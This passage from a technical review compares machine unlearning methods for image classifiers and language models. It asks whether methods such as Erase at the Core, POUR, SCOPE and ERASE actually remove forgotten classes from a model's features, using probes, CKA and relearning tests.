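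The combined score also limits how far others can reproduce the method. Lee and colleagues chose every method's settings by searching for the highest score, and four of the score's nine parts require a retrained model. An owner would therefore need a retrained model to tune Erase at the Core this way, and could deploy that model instead.

### Other datasets and harder classes

On CIFAR-100, with ten of the 100 classes forgotten, Erase at the Core was less effective. Its absolute IDI was 0.291, the lowest of the methods tested but well above the retrained model's 0. Its features were less similar to the original model's than the retrained model's were (CKA of 0.620 against 0.726), but this gap was much smaller than on ImageNet-1K. Test accuracy on the retained classes was 74.80%, close to the original's 75.26%.

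It left more information behind in Swin-Tiny, an image transformer, where the absolute IDI was 0.477. For that network, Lee and colleagues used a version without the intermediate classification losses.

The most informative test removed the 100 ImageNet-1K classes closest to the CUB bird photographs. Here, the Erase at the Core model had a CKA of 0.779 with the original model, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.787, and an absolute IDI of 0.203. By these two measures, it came fairly close to retraining.

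Erase at the Core did not reduce the model's ability to recognise birds. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on CUB was 45.46%, slightly above the original model's 43.00% and about twice the retrained model's 22.82%. DUCK came much closer to retraining, with 29.09%. Single-layer contrastive unlearning had the same problem as Erase at the Core, with 46.73%. Both methods stop the model from using what it learned about specific ImageNet-1K classes, but they seem to leave the general bird features that those classes helped to create. An owner who wants to remove a whole subject, such as all birds, should therefore test the features on related images from outside the forget set.

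### Which parts of the method matter

Lee and colleagues removed or changed parts of Erase at the Core and repeated the test with 100 random ImageNet-1K classes.

| Version | Test retain accuracy (%) | CKA with original | Absolute IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.84 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Classification loss at the head only | 74.40 | 0.593 | 0.205 |
| No auxiliary modules | 73.48 | 0.631 | 0.233 |
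| Losses at two extra blocks in stage 4 | 74.54 | 0.560 | 0.100 |
| Layer weights 0, 0, 1 and 1 | 71.46 | 0.357 | 0.100 |
| Layer weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 | 72.49 | 0.399 | 0.074 |

The version without modules had a raw IDI of −0.233, so its features held less information about the forget set than the retrained model's. Lee and colleagues conclude that the modules keep the losses from distorting the early layers too much.

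They also credit the intermediate classification losses with protecting the retained classes, but the table shows slightly higher accuracy without them. Those losses did bring the IDI closer to 0.

With no weight on the first two stages, training still reached an absolute IDI of 0.100, so most of the benefit comes from the later half of the network. Supervising all four depths seems to matter less than supervising at least one depth before the last layer.

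The results are sensitive to the settings in ways the IDI does not show. Changing the layer weights from 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 hardly affected the IDI, but nearest-neighbour accuracy on the Office-Home pictures fell from 76.83% to 64.68%, compared with 78.33% for the retrained model. All six alternative settings scored at least six points lower than the chosen one. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the chosen setting is better or its score was partly luck.

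Lee and colleagues suggest that their multi-layer losses can strengthen other methods, but the gains were small. Adding the losses to DUCK lowered the absolute IDI from 0.538 to 0.511 and CKA with the original from 0.902 to 0.877, and raised test retain accuracy by 0.7 points. Adding them to COLA changed the IDI from 0.867 to 0.846 and left CKA and accuracy almost unchanged. So the large effect depends on combining several depths with the contrastive loss, and extra depth does not fix a method that leaves the forgotten class intact.

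### Tying the head to the class means

Gao and colleagues prevent the head from changing independently of the features, rather than adding a loss on the features. An ordinary unlearning loss then has to act on the features.

The class-mean head is computed from the network's features instead of being trained. At the start of each epoch, the procedure runs every training image, including those of the forgotten class, through the feature extractor and computes the mean features of each class. It subtracts the overall mean from each class mean, scales each result to length 1, and uses these vectors as the rows of the head. The head then stays frozen for the rest of the epoch while the unlearning method updates the feature extractor. This adds one forward pass through the data per epoch.

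Rebuilding the head blocks the edits that make superficial forgetting easy. The head has no bias to lower, and the row for the forgotten class cannot be reversed because it always points towards that class's own mean. Rebuilding also prevents a shortcut that Habbati and colleagues found when they froze the final layers, where the earlier layers could apparently satisfy the loss by shifting the forgotten images as a group.

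The three-class example from earlier shows why. Suppose unlearning moves every class-1 image from $m_1$ to $-m_1$. With the old head, these images score −1 for class 1 and 0.5 for the other two, so forget accuracy is zero. After the head is rebuilt, its row for class 1 is $-m_1$, and the same images score 1 for class 1 and −0.19 for the others, so the model recognises them again. To keep forget accuracy low after rebuilding, training has to scatter the images or mix them with other classes.

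The table shows results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, in percent, on test images.

| Method | Probe, ordinary head | Probe, class-mean head | Forget accuracy, class-mean head | Retain accuracy, class-mean head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 | 94.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 | 92.51 |
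| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 | 91.79 |

UNSIR changes the most. Its probe result falls to 31.16%, while retain accuracy stays almost the same. The nearest-centre rule recognises only 9.29% of the forgotten images, about the same as guessing. Because its probe result is far below the retrained model's, UNSIR fails retrain equivalence, but it comes much closer to knowledge deletion.

The drawback is that forgetting at the output is no longer easy. The model still classifies 80.70% of the forgotten images correctly with random labels, and 12.91% even with UNSIR. For random labels and SalUn, the class-mean head mostly exposes how little the method was already removing. An owner could later reduce this accuracy to zero by deleting the forgotten class's row, without changing the features.

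The class-mean head may not explain all of the improvement. Gao and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high with this head for random labels and SalUn, and 50 times as high for SCRUB, so larger updates may account for some of the change in the features. UNSIR and NegGrad+ are better comparisons because they kept the same learning rate on CIFAR-10. Only one of the two improved, though it improved greatly.

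Gao and colleagues also say that the class-mean versions consistently leave less for a probe to find than retraining does, but this holds in 19 of the 30 combinations of method and forgetting task they report. UNSIR is the only method for which it holds on all six tasks. Ten of the 19 are single-class tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the results vary most with the choice of class. On Tiny-ImageNet, the class-mean head lowers retain accuracy by about two to five points compared with the original model.

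### Contracting the forgotten images to a point

In *OPC*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) try to remove all useful information about the forget set from the features, a stricter goal than matching a retrained model. Their method, One-Point Contraction, minimises the sum of the usual classification loss on the retain set and the length of the logit vector on the forget set. The second term pushes the logits of forgotten images towards zero.

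Short logit vectors force the model to be unsure. With $C$ classes and a logit vector no longer than $r$, the entropy of the predicted probabilities is greater than

$$\log\left(1+(C-1)\,e^{-r\sqrt{C/(C-1)}}\right).$$

For ten classes and $r=0.1$, this is 2.21, close to the maximum entropy of 2.30, which a uniform guess would give. Jung and colleagues also found that retrained models have shorter feature vectors and higher entropy on the forget set, so the target partly matches the effect of retraining.

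However, the loss applies to the logits. Jung and colleagues argue that contracting either the logits or the features will work because the head can stretch a vector only by a limited factor. This limit guarantees that short features produce short logits, but long features can produce short logits too, so contracting the logits may not contract the features.

The three-class example has a solution that changes only the biases and leaves the features as they were. It keeps the original rows $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ and sets the biases to −1, 0.5 and 0.5. Class-1 images then score exactly (0, 0, 0), the best possible result for the forget term. Class-2 images score (−1.5, 1.5, 0) and class-3 images score (−1.5, 0, 1.5), so the model still classifies both correctly.

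Training can end at a different solution. Jung and colleagues found that their method resisted attempts to recover the forgotten classes better than 12 others on CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers, so training probably changed the features in their runs. Applying the loss directly to the features would rule out the shortcut.

Even perfect contraction of the features would not always delete a class. Suppose that all class-1 images in the example have features at the origin, while the other classes stay at $m_2$ and $m_3$. A new head can classify every image correctly by giving class 1 a constant score of 0.5 and using $m_2$ and $m_3$ as the rows for the other classes, because no other class has features at the origin. If several classes contract to the same point, a new classifier cannot distinguish them, but it can still detect that an image belongs to one of them. Jung and colleagues' class-wise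 tests removed three classes at once, which is the more favourable case for forgetting.

### Making forgotten images look unseen

The methods described so far are meant to hide which class an image belongs to. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents SURE, which is meant to hide whether the model was trained on the image. SURE compares the forget set with a validation set of unseen images from the same distribution.

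SURE attaches a small two-layer network to the features and trains it to tell forget-set images from validation images. A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and this small network passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. Each update therefore makes the small network better at telling the two sets apart while changing the feature extractor to make that harder. SURE also trains on the retain set in the ordinary way to preserve accuracy.

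This suits requests to remove individual examples. If someone asks to remove 100 of the 5,000 cat photographs in CIFAR-10, the model's features for those photographs should afterwards look like its features for cat photographs it was not trained on.

Sepahvand and colleagues tested this with a membership attack on the features. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell forget-set images from test images, and compared its success on each unlearned model with that on a retrained one. With ten images to forget from one class, SURE came closest to the retrained model. At the best epoch of each run, and averaged over five forget sets, SURE's forget accuracy was 1.0 percentage point from the retrained model's, compared with 2.0 for SCRUB and 4.2 for random labelling. Over the best five epochs, the gaps were 2.5 points for SURE, 3.9 for SCRUB and 14.6 for random labelling, so SURE depended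 less on stopping at the right moment than random labelling did.

The adversarial loss is less suitable for forgetting whole classes. When the seen and unseen images belong to the same class, features that identify the class do not help tell them apart, so the loss does not push the network to remove those features. SURE matched retraining well on output accuracy and membership inference when forgetting a whole class, but training on the retain set could account for the drop in accuracy on that class. A linear probe would show whether the features still encode the class.

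*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the adversarial idea to language models, using it to make the features of toxic text indistinguishable from those of harmless text, token by token.

### Moving the weights away from the original

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) work on the weights instead of the features. They regularise the weights during unlearning to make the forgotten data harder to recover. According to Dolgova and colleagues, the paper relates how far a model's weights have moved from the original's to how much the model relearns when it trains further on only the retain set.

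Distance between weights is only an indirect measure of forgetting. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections to the next layer, can change the weights a lot without changing any output. Sepahvand and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of each unlearned model to match the retrained one as closely as possible before comparing them. After that correction, models with weights closer to the retrained model's generally matched its behaviour better. The objection to low CKA also applies to distance from the original model.

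### Compressing the features after the network

*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) keeps the original network's weights fixed and trains a small map $f$ between the feature extractor and the head. The map is linear or a shallow neural network, so it has far fewer parameters than the whole model.

They start from mutual information. The new features should keep everything the old ones held about retained images and carry no information about which forget-set image they came from. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so they derive upper bounds, which become two squared distances:

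$$\mathcal L_r=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}_{i\in\text{retain}}\lVert z_i-f(z_i)\rVert^2,\qquad
\mathcal L_f=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}_{i\in\text{forget},\,j\in\text{all}}\lVert z_j-f(z_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The first keeps retained images where they were. The second uses squared distance to compare each transformed forget-set image with images from the whole dataset. For any point $y$, the average squared distance to the features of all images equals the squared distance to their mean $\bar z$ plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when every forgotten image lies exactly at $\bar z$. Almudévar and Ortega say that this comparison makes forgotten images indistinguishable from the general population, but the general population is spread out around $\bar z$.

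Placing all the forgotten images at the average has the same weakness as One-Point Contraction, because a new head may easily recognise a single forgotten class gathered at one point. It also helps explain why Representation Unlearning had the largest feature mismatch on the forget set in the CIFAR-100 experiment by Dolgova and colleagues, since nothing in retraining would place all those images at the average.

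A second version needs no retain-set images, only the number of training images in each class and the rows of the head, which it uses as substitutes for the class means. Neural collapse only partly justifies this substitution, because it fixes each row's direction but not its length, and the rows do not include the common centre of the means. The substitution is least reliable for networks whose training stopped well before collapse.

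The added map also works only when users receive just predictions or transformed features, and so never have access to the original features. Anyone who receives the weights can remove the map and train a new head on the original features, which still encode the forgotten classes as clearly as before.

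## Removing or moving feature directions

Other methods start by calculating which directions in feature space carry the forgotten class, then remove those directions or move the class along them.

Projection is the simplest such edit. If a vector $v$ of length 1 points along the direction that carries the class, the new features are

$$z' = z-(v\cdot z)\,v .$$

This deletes the component along $v$ and keeps everything at right angles to it. The direction can come from the class's mean features, the head's row for the class, or a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of the size of the class's features.

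### What projection costs a retained class

In a simple example, features have two coordinates and three classes are equally common. The mean of the forgotten class F is (6, 0), and the means of the retained classes A and B are (3, 1) and (0, −1). The features of individual images scatter around their class mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The mean of F lies on the horizontal axis, so projection sets the first coordinate of every image to zero.

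Class A shares part of that direction, and most of the distance between A and B lay along it. Projection reduces the distance between their means from 3.6 to 2, which lowers the accuracy of the best possible classifier for A and B alone from 96% to 84%.

Class F is now centred at 0, halfway between A at 1 and B at −1. A new classifier for all three classes recognises 38% of F's images, down from 94%. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the new classifier would recognise 95% of F's images after the projection, and about 98% of A's and B's. Reducing the spread within each class therefore limits the damage to A and B but also makes F easier to recognise.

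### POUR and its proof of optimality

In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe POUR-P, which projects out the direction of the head's row for the forgotten class. Under neural collapse, that row points at the class mean, and the class means form a regular simplex. Deleting one corner and projecting the others gives a regular simplex with one fewer corner. In the three-class example from earlier sections, $m_1$ lands on the origin, and $m_2$ and $m_3$ end up on opposite sides of it, separated by the largest possible angle.

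"Provably optimal" refers to two results in their Theorem 4.2:

- On the projected features of the retained classes, the nearest-centre rule makes as few errors as any classifier could. The arrangement of these classes also matches a retrained model's, apart from rotation and scale.
- The model gives every retained class the same probability on images of the forgotten class.

The theorem assumes equally common classes, full neural collapse, and features that scatter equally in all directions around each class mean. The second result holds only in the limit as that scatter shrinks to zero.

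In that limit, the model maps every forgotten image to the origin, where a new classifier could recognise the class perfectly, as with One-Point Contraction. The proof of optimality therefore doesn't imply that the knowledge has been deleted. It also doesn't show that a retrained model would map the forgotten images to the origin.

The experiments show the same split between outputs and features. On CIFAR-10, POUR-P brought forget accuracy to zero and kept retain accuracy at 94.97%, slightly above the original model's 94.47%. But when Cai and colleagues used it to unlearn one CIFAR-100 class, a new linear probe still recognised 75.11% of the test images from that class.

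A second version, POUR-D, trains the feature extractor to reproduce the projected features on the forget set. The table gives CKA with the retrained model.

| Model | CIFAR-10, forget set | CIFAR-10, retain set | CIFAR-100, forget set | CIFAR-100, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DELETE | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
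| POUR-D | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Le and colleagues rank POUR-D first among the methods that use only the forget set. On CIFAR-10, POUR-D moves the forgotten images slightly closer to their arrangement in the retrained model, but fine-tuning moves them much closer. On CIFAR-100, the original model before unlearning is more similar to the retrained model than POUR-D is, on both sets of images.

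Their segmentation test shows that removing one class's directions can harm retained classes that share them. Removing "dog" from a network trained on PASCAL VOC cut the overlap between predicted and true dog regions from 90.98% to zero, but it also lowered the overlap for the other categories by 6.3 points on average. Removing "bicycle" lowered it for the other categories by only 1.4 points. A likely reason is that dogs share more features with the other categories, several of which are animals.

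### Editing several layers

POUR-P acts only on the features that enter the head. The method in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, called DAMP, divides the network into five stages and edits the weights of the layer that follows each one:

1. Compute the mean input to that layer for every class.
2. Subtract from the forgotten class's mean whatever a weighted sum of the retained means can reproduce. Scale the remainder to length 1 and call it $q$.
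3. Train a probe to tell forgotten images from retained ones at this stage, and record its accuracy $a$.
4. Replace the layer's weights $W$ with $W(I-\alpha\,qq^\top)$, where $\alpha=(2a-1)\,\ell/5$ at stage $\ell$, or zero if $a$ is below one half.

Because $q$ is at right angles to every retained mean, the edit leaves the layer's response to those means unchanged. The response to a single retained image can still change, since images vary around their class mean. In the two-dimensional example, the means of A and B span the whole plane, so step 2 leaves no remainder and DAMP would skip class F.

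The edits grow stronger with depth because early layers detect edges and textures that many classes share, while later layers respond to particular classes. With a probe accuracy of 90%, $\alpha$ is 0.32 at stage 2 and 0.8 at stage 5.

The strongest edit is applied to the head, the layer after stage 5, so it changes the class scores but not the features. Training a new head bypasses this edit. The features that enter the head change only through the weaker edits in earlier layers.

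DAMP reached 0% forget accuracy in every single-class test. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retain accuracy was 86.20%, against 85.96% after retraining. But when a five-layer network had to forget ten Tiny-ImageNet classes at once, retain accuracy fell from 54.78% to 34.68%. The evidence on features consists of plots, comparisons of class distances and a probe for separating forgotten from retained images, but doesn't include a new head's accuracy on the forgotten classes.

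In some runs, the researchers raised $\alpha$ by hand. For an image transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, they added 3.0 at every stage, which puts $\alpha$ between 3 and 4. The edit multiplies the response along $q$ by $1-\alpha$, so these settings reverse the response and make it two to three times as strong. This resembles the reversed head row that ordinary unlearning methods produce, and is no longer removal.

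### Successive requests

In *FG-OrIU*, Feng, Tu and colleagues (2026) address incremental unlearning, where deletion requests arrive one after another. They first tested whether earlier methods for this task had changed the features. They froze each unlearned face-recognition network and trained a new head on images of all 100 people. Accuracy on the forgotten people returned to between 15% and 70% of its original level.

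That range doesn't separate what unlearning left behind from what a new head could recover from any good face network. The retrained model in these experiments can't show how much a new head could recover after proper retraining, because it was trained for only as many epochs as the unlearning methods and recognised just 9.77% of the retained people's images after the first request.

FG-OrIU computes two sets of directions at every layer by SVD, one set that accounts for 99% of the squared size of the forgotten images' features and one that does the same for the retained images. Let $P_f$ and $P_r$ be the projections onto the two sets, and $h_f$ and $h_r$ the current features of a forgotten and a retained image. Training minimises

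$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda_1\sum_{\text{layers}}\lVert P_f h_f\rVert^2+\lambda_2\sum_{\text{layers}}\lVert h_r-P_r h_r\rVert^2 ,$$

where the first term is the classification loss on retained images. The second term pushes forgotten images out of the directions they used to occupy, and the third keeps retained images in theirs. Only small added matrices train; the original weights and the head stay frozen, and the additions merge into the weights afterwards.

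The loss doesn't determine where the forgotten images go. In the two-dimensional example with a standard deviation of 0.25, the horizontal direction alone accounts for more than 99% of the squared size of F's features. Moving all of class F from (6, 0) to (0, 5) would bring the second term close to zero, but F would still be easy to separate from A and B.

The method also changes each gradient $g$ before using it, which is meant to make updates act on forgotten features and not on retained ones. However, the printed formula reduces to $g(P_f-P_r)$. For a retained feature $x$ that lies within the retained directions and at right angles to the forgotten ones, this gives $-gx$, which is the same size as the original $gx$ but has the opposite sign. Anyone who reimplements the method should use the product $gP_f(I-P_r)$ instead, because it gives zero for every feature within the retained directions,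 as Feng and colleagues say they want.

After FG-OrIU handled four requests, each to forget 20 of the 100 people, accuracy was zero on the 80 forgotten people and 80.51% on the remaining 20, above the original model's 74.47%. Feng and colleagues report that a new head could not recover the forgotten people. They also tried to rebuild three photographs from the last layer's features. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the rebuilt images scored 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.34 to 0.75 for four earlier methods.

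### What retained classes pay for shared directions

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, calculate the lowest possible price of a fixed linear edit. They require that no linear classifier can tell the forgotten classes apart from one another, and they measure the price by how much the retained classes' scores change. If every class scatters around its mean in the same way, the edit has to remove every direction in which the forgotten class means differ. Let $P_U$ be the projection onto those directions. When the retained images' features are uncorrelated and equally large in all directions, the lowest possible price is

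$$\sum_{r\ \text{retained}}\lVert P_U w_r\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose two forgotten class means differ only along the horizontal axis. The damage to a retained class is then the square of its head row's horizontal component, which is 0 for the row (0, 1), 0.36 for (0.6, 0.8), and 1 for (1, 0). More general feature distributions give a similar formula after rescaling.

In a fully collapsed network, the retained classes' scores would not change, because each retained row has the same inner product with every forgotten mean, so its inner product with the difference between any two of them is zero. But in all the networks that Cai and colleagues tested, the differences between forgotten classes lay almost entirely within the span of the retained rows. The formula predicted the measured change in scores with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00.

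The theorem covers only fixed linear edits, and it applies only when at least two classes have to be forgotten, since a single class has no differences to remove. SCOPE avoids the price by editing some images and not others:

$$z' = z-g(z)\,P_Q\,z .$$

Here $P_Q$ projects onto the directions to remove, and the gate $g(z)$ is between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 1 when a forgotten class has the highest weight score and close to 0 when a retained class does.

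In a speaker-recognition network that had to forget ten voices, a new head recognised 92.4% of the retained speakers' recordings with the gate, compared with 80.9% when the same directions were removed from every recording. It recognised none of the forgotten speakers' recordings in either case.

Nonlinear classifiers recovered more. When 20 classes had to be forgotten, they recovered no more from the unlearned model than from a retrained one in 46 of 50 tests, which is a weaker result than knowledge deletion.

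### Why a moved class can leave a trace

ERASE, a later method that shares three authors with SCOPE, moves each forgotten image onto a retained class. Moving only the class mean isn't enough. Suppose a retained class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an edit shifts a forgotten class to the same mean but leaves its standard deviation at 3. A detector that flags every value more than 1.57 from the mean catches 60% of the forgotten images and wrongly flags 12% of the retained ones. A linear detector would find nothing, because the two means are equal.

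Projection leaves traces for a related reason. It deletes some coordinates but doesn't make the forgotten class resemble any retained class in the others.

Cai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $P$ be the distribution of a retained class's features, and $Q$ the distribution of the forgotten images that the edit moves onto it. Let $\pi$ be the share of the forgotten class that goes to this target. If all classes are equally common and the head gives each moved image its target's label, the best possible classifier recognises at most

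$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\pi-1-\log\pi}$$

of those images as the forgotten class. The numerator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

If the edit spreads one class evenly over 99 others, $\pi$ is 1/99 and the denominator is 3.61. A divergence of 0.1 then limits recovery to 2.8%. With two retained classes, the same divergence gives a limit of 52%. Spreading the class over 99 others lowers the limit because each retained class then has 99 times as many images of its own as moved ones, so a classifier is usually right to choose the retained class.

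For the class with a standard deviation of 3, the divergence is 2.90 and the bound is 80%, even with 99 targets. This bound is weak, since the best classifier would recover only about 23%. A similar bound limits how well a detector can tell moved images from real ones, but spreading the class over more targets doesn't lower it. The detector is certain to stay at chance only if $Q$ and $P$ match exactly.

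### How ERASE moves the features

ERASE handles each image sent to the service as follows:

1. Remove every feature direction that the head ignores. This leaves the logits unchanged but deletes information that a new classifier could use.
2. If the head predicts a forgotten class $c$, choose a retained class $k$ at random as the target. Record the choice, so that the same image always gets the same features.
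3. Move the image from its own class to the target.
4. Shift the features along the head's row for the predicted class until the head is almost certain of it. Retained images get this shift too, because a shift applied only to moved images would give them away.

The third step is

$$u=\theta_k+\Gamma\,(z-\mu_c),\qquad
\Gamma=\Sigma_c^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_c^{1/2}R\,\Sigma_c^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_c^{-1/2},$$

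where $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of the forgotten class after step 1, and $\theta_k$ and $R$ are those of the target. With one feature, $\Gamma$ is the target's standard deviation divided by the forgotten class's, so the example above would shrink by a factor of three. If both classes are Gaussian, this map matches them exactly and moves the images as little as possible on average. It also keeps different images distinct, so the features remain useful for new tasks.

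ERASE needs no retained images when an unlearning request arrives, but the service must already have stored the overall mean and covariance of the class-balanced features. Subtracting the forgotten class means from the overall mean gives the centre of the retained classes. ERASE then estimates each target's location from the head's row for that class and takes its shape from the forgotten classes.

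ERASE-M replaces these estimates with measurements. Before it receives any unlearning request, the service stores the number of images, the mean and the covariance for every class, or a mixture of several Gaussians for classes with enough images.

The table compares the two versions. The first two columns give accuracy on the forgotten classes, averaged over the same 21 combinations of dataset, network and forget-set size as the LEACE results. The last column gives a detector's score on the earlier ranking test with 20 forgotten CIFAR-100 classes, where a score of 50% is chance.

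| Features | New linear head (%) | Small nonlinear network (%) | Detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.11 | 82.65 | 96.4 |
| Retrained | 78.44 | 80.94 | 89.8 |
| ERASE | 0.05 | 3.01 | 90.4 |
| ERASE-M | 0.04 | 0.09 | 50.4 |

Both versions come close to knowledge deletion, but only ERASE-M hides whether an image belongs to a forgotten class. The shape of the feature distribution matters, as the theory predicts. When the researchers made ERASE-M match only the class means, a nonlinear detector's average score over the 21 combinations rose from 54.1% to 73.8%, while a linear detector's stayed near 54%.

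ERASE also worked on face recognition, the service that motivates it. When it was used to forget one of 100 people, a new head recognised 98.89% of that person's test photographs from the original features and none from the edited ones.

### ERASE leaves the weights unchanged

Like Representation Unlearning, ERASE edits only the features that a service releases and leaves the feature extractor and the head unchanged. It therefore does not protect a model whose owner shares its weights.

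The service also has to keep recognising the forgotten class to hide it. In a face service, the model must identify a person's photographs each time they arrive, and the service must keep the mean of that person's features and the map $\Gamma$. ERASE may therefore satisfy a request not to be identified by the service's customers, but not a request to remove the photographs' influence from the model.

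POUR-P and SCOPE have the same limit, because both apply their edit after an unchanged feature extractor.

| Method | What it changes | Needed at the time of the request | Retained images needed | Standard for the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POUR-P | Released features | The head's row or the forgotten class mean | No | Fails knowledge deletion |
| POUR-D | Extractor weights | Weights and forget-set images | No | Limited or no progress towards the retrained model |
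| DAMP | Weights after five stages | Weights and images of all classes | Yes | Not tested with a new head for the forgotten classes |
| FG-OrIU | Weights in every layer | Weights and images of all classes | Yes | Near knowledge deletion for a new linear head |
| SCOPE | Released features | Head and forget-set images | No | Near knowledge deletion for a new linear head |
| ERASE | Released features | Head, forget-set images, stored overall mean and covariance | No | Near knowledge deletion, but detectable |
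| ERASE-M | Released features | Head, forget-set images, stored statistics for every class | No | Near knowledge deletion, and close to undetectable |

None of these methods has reproduced a retrained model's features for the forgotten classes. Of the methods that change the weights, only FG-OrIU has results in which a new head fails to recover those classes.

An owner who has to share weights but no longer has the retained images might combine POUR-D with ERASE-M. POUR-D trains an extractor to reproduce projected features, and the same training could use ERASE-M's moved features instead. Neither paper tests this. The new extractor would only approximate the moved features, so the owner would have to repeat the linear, nonlinear and detection tests on its features before releasing the weights.

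## Applying these tests to language models

The one-number edit that makes an image classifier forget a class has no direct counterpart in a language model, because the model's final layer has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and none for a fact or topic. If a model had to forget that a certain novelist writes historical fiction, lowering the scores of "historical" and "fiction" would stop it from using those words about anyone. Superficial forgetting is still possible, because the last few layers can learn to lower those scores only when the question is about that novelist.

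Unlearning requests also differ more in purpose. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* that researchers use the term for removing the influence of data, refusing unsafe requests, suppressing copyrighted text and updating facts, and measure success differently for each.

A retrained model is rarely available for comparison, because retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for almost any request. Many experiments avoid this cost by adding the material to be forgotten during fine-tuning, a short later stage of training. The TOFU benchmark, for example, uses profiles of fictitious authors, who don't appear in the earlier training text. A researcher can therefore get a retrained model by repeating only the fine-tuning without the profiles to be forgotten. This shortcut doesn't work when a model's owner has to remove something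 from the original training text.

| Test | What changes for a language model |
|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | Zero is the wrong target, because a model that never read a text can still predict many of its words |
| CKA | The tester has to choose token positions as well as a layer, and one fact barely affects the score |
| Linear probe | There is no fixed list of classes, so the tester has to write alternative answers and hold out some wordings of the question |
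| Moving activations between models | The test carries over, with the probability of the answer in place of class accuracy |
| Relearning | The test carries over, but relearning may restore general fluency as well as the forgotten text |

### Four outcomes of unlearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning runs by whether the forgetting is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. They call it catastrophic when accuracy falls sharply on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible when relearning, a brief period of further training, brings forget accuracy almost back to its original level. Relearning can use the forget set, retained text or unrelated text, but no more data than the forget set contains. The two distinctions give four regimes, and the goal is irreversible forgetting that is not catastrophic.

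The main experiments tested unlearning of scientific abstracts and computer code in Yi-6B, and of mathematics problems in Qwen2.5-7B. The six main methods were random labelling, gradient ascent alone and with each of two kinds of protection for retained data, and negative preference optimization (NPO) with and without such protection. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent that penalises the model for assigning high probability to the forget set.

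The table gives results for Yi-6B after relearning on the forget set. Each pair lists forget accuracy, then retain accuracy, in percent. The original model scored 78.9 and 65.5.

| Method | Learning rate | Deletion requests | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 64.9 |
| Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 6 | 36.3 / 36.1 | 70.5 / 58.7 |
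| Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 |
| NPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | 50.1 / 52.3 | 82.7 / 65.5 |
| NPO | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 6 | 71.6 / 59.4 | 71.2 / 59.4 |
| NPO | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 100 | 37.8 / 37.9 | 57.0 / 45.6 |

Forgetting is catastrophic in both the first and third rows, but it is reversible only in the first. Milder, reversible forgetting is typical after a single request and can also follow repeated requests at a low learning rate. For example, UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own adjusted outputs, lowered forget accuracy to 46.5% and retain accuracy to 59.4%, and relearning restored them to 79.5% and 65.1%. Xu and colleagues also describe the forgetting in the fifth row as mild and easily reversed, but relearning didn't raise forget accuracy at all in that case.

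The fourth regime is rare. Some runs with WAGLE, which concentrates the updates on the most influential weights, came close to it. In Qwen3-8B, forget accuracy fell from 78.3% to 48.5% and recovered only to 53.2% after relearning on unrelated text. Retain accuracy ended at 59.2%, down from 63.0%. But unrelated text is the weakest of the three kinds of relearning data, so these runs may not have withstood relearning on the forget set itself.

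### What moves a model from one regime to another

The learning rate and the number of requests had the largest effects. The first and third rows differ only in learning rate, and the second and third only in the number of requests. The method also mattered, since NPO left more of the model intact than gradient ascent did at the same settings.

The mathematics experiments followed the same pattern. Six unlearning requests, carried out by gradient ascent at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 80.1% to zero. Relearning raised it to 83.2%. After unlearning at ten times that learning rate, relearning raised the score only to 1.1%.

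Xu and colleagues explain the difference by how widely the weight changes spread. With two layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ and changes $E_1$ and $E_2$, and leaving out the nonlinear steps, the output changes by

$$(W_2+E_2)(W_1+E_1)-W_2W_1=E_2W_1+W_2E_1+E_2E_1 .$$

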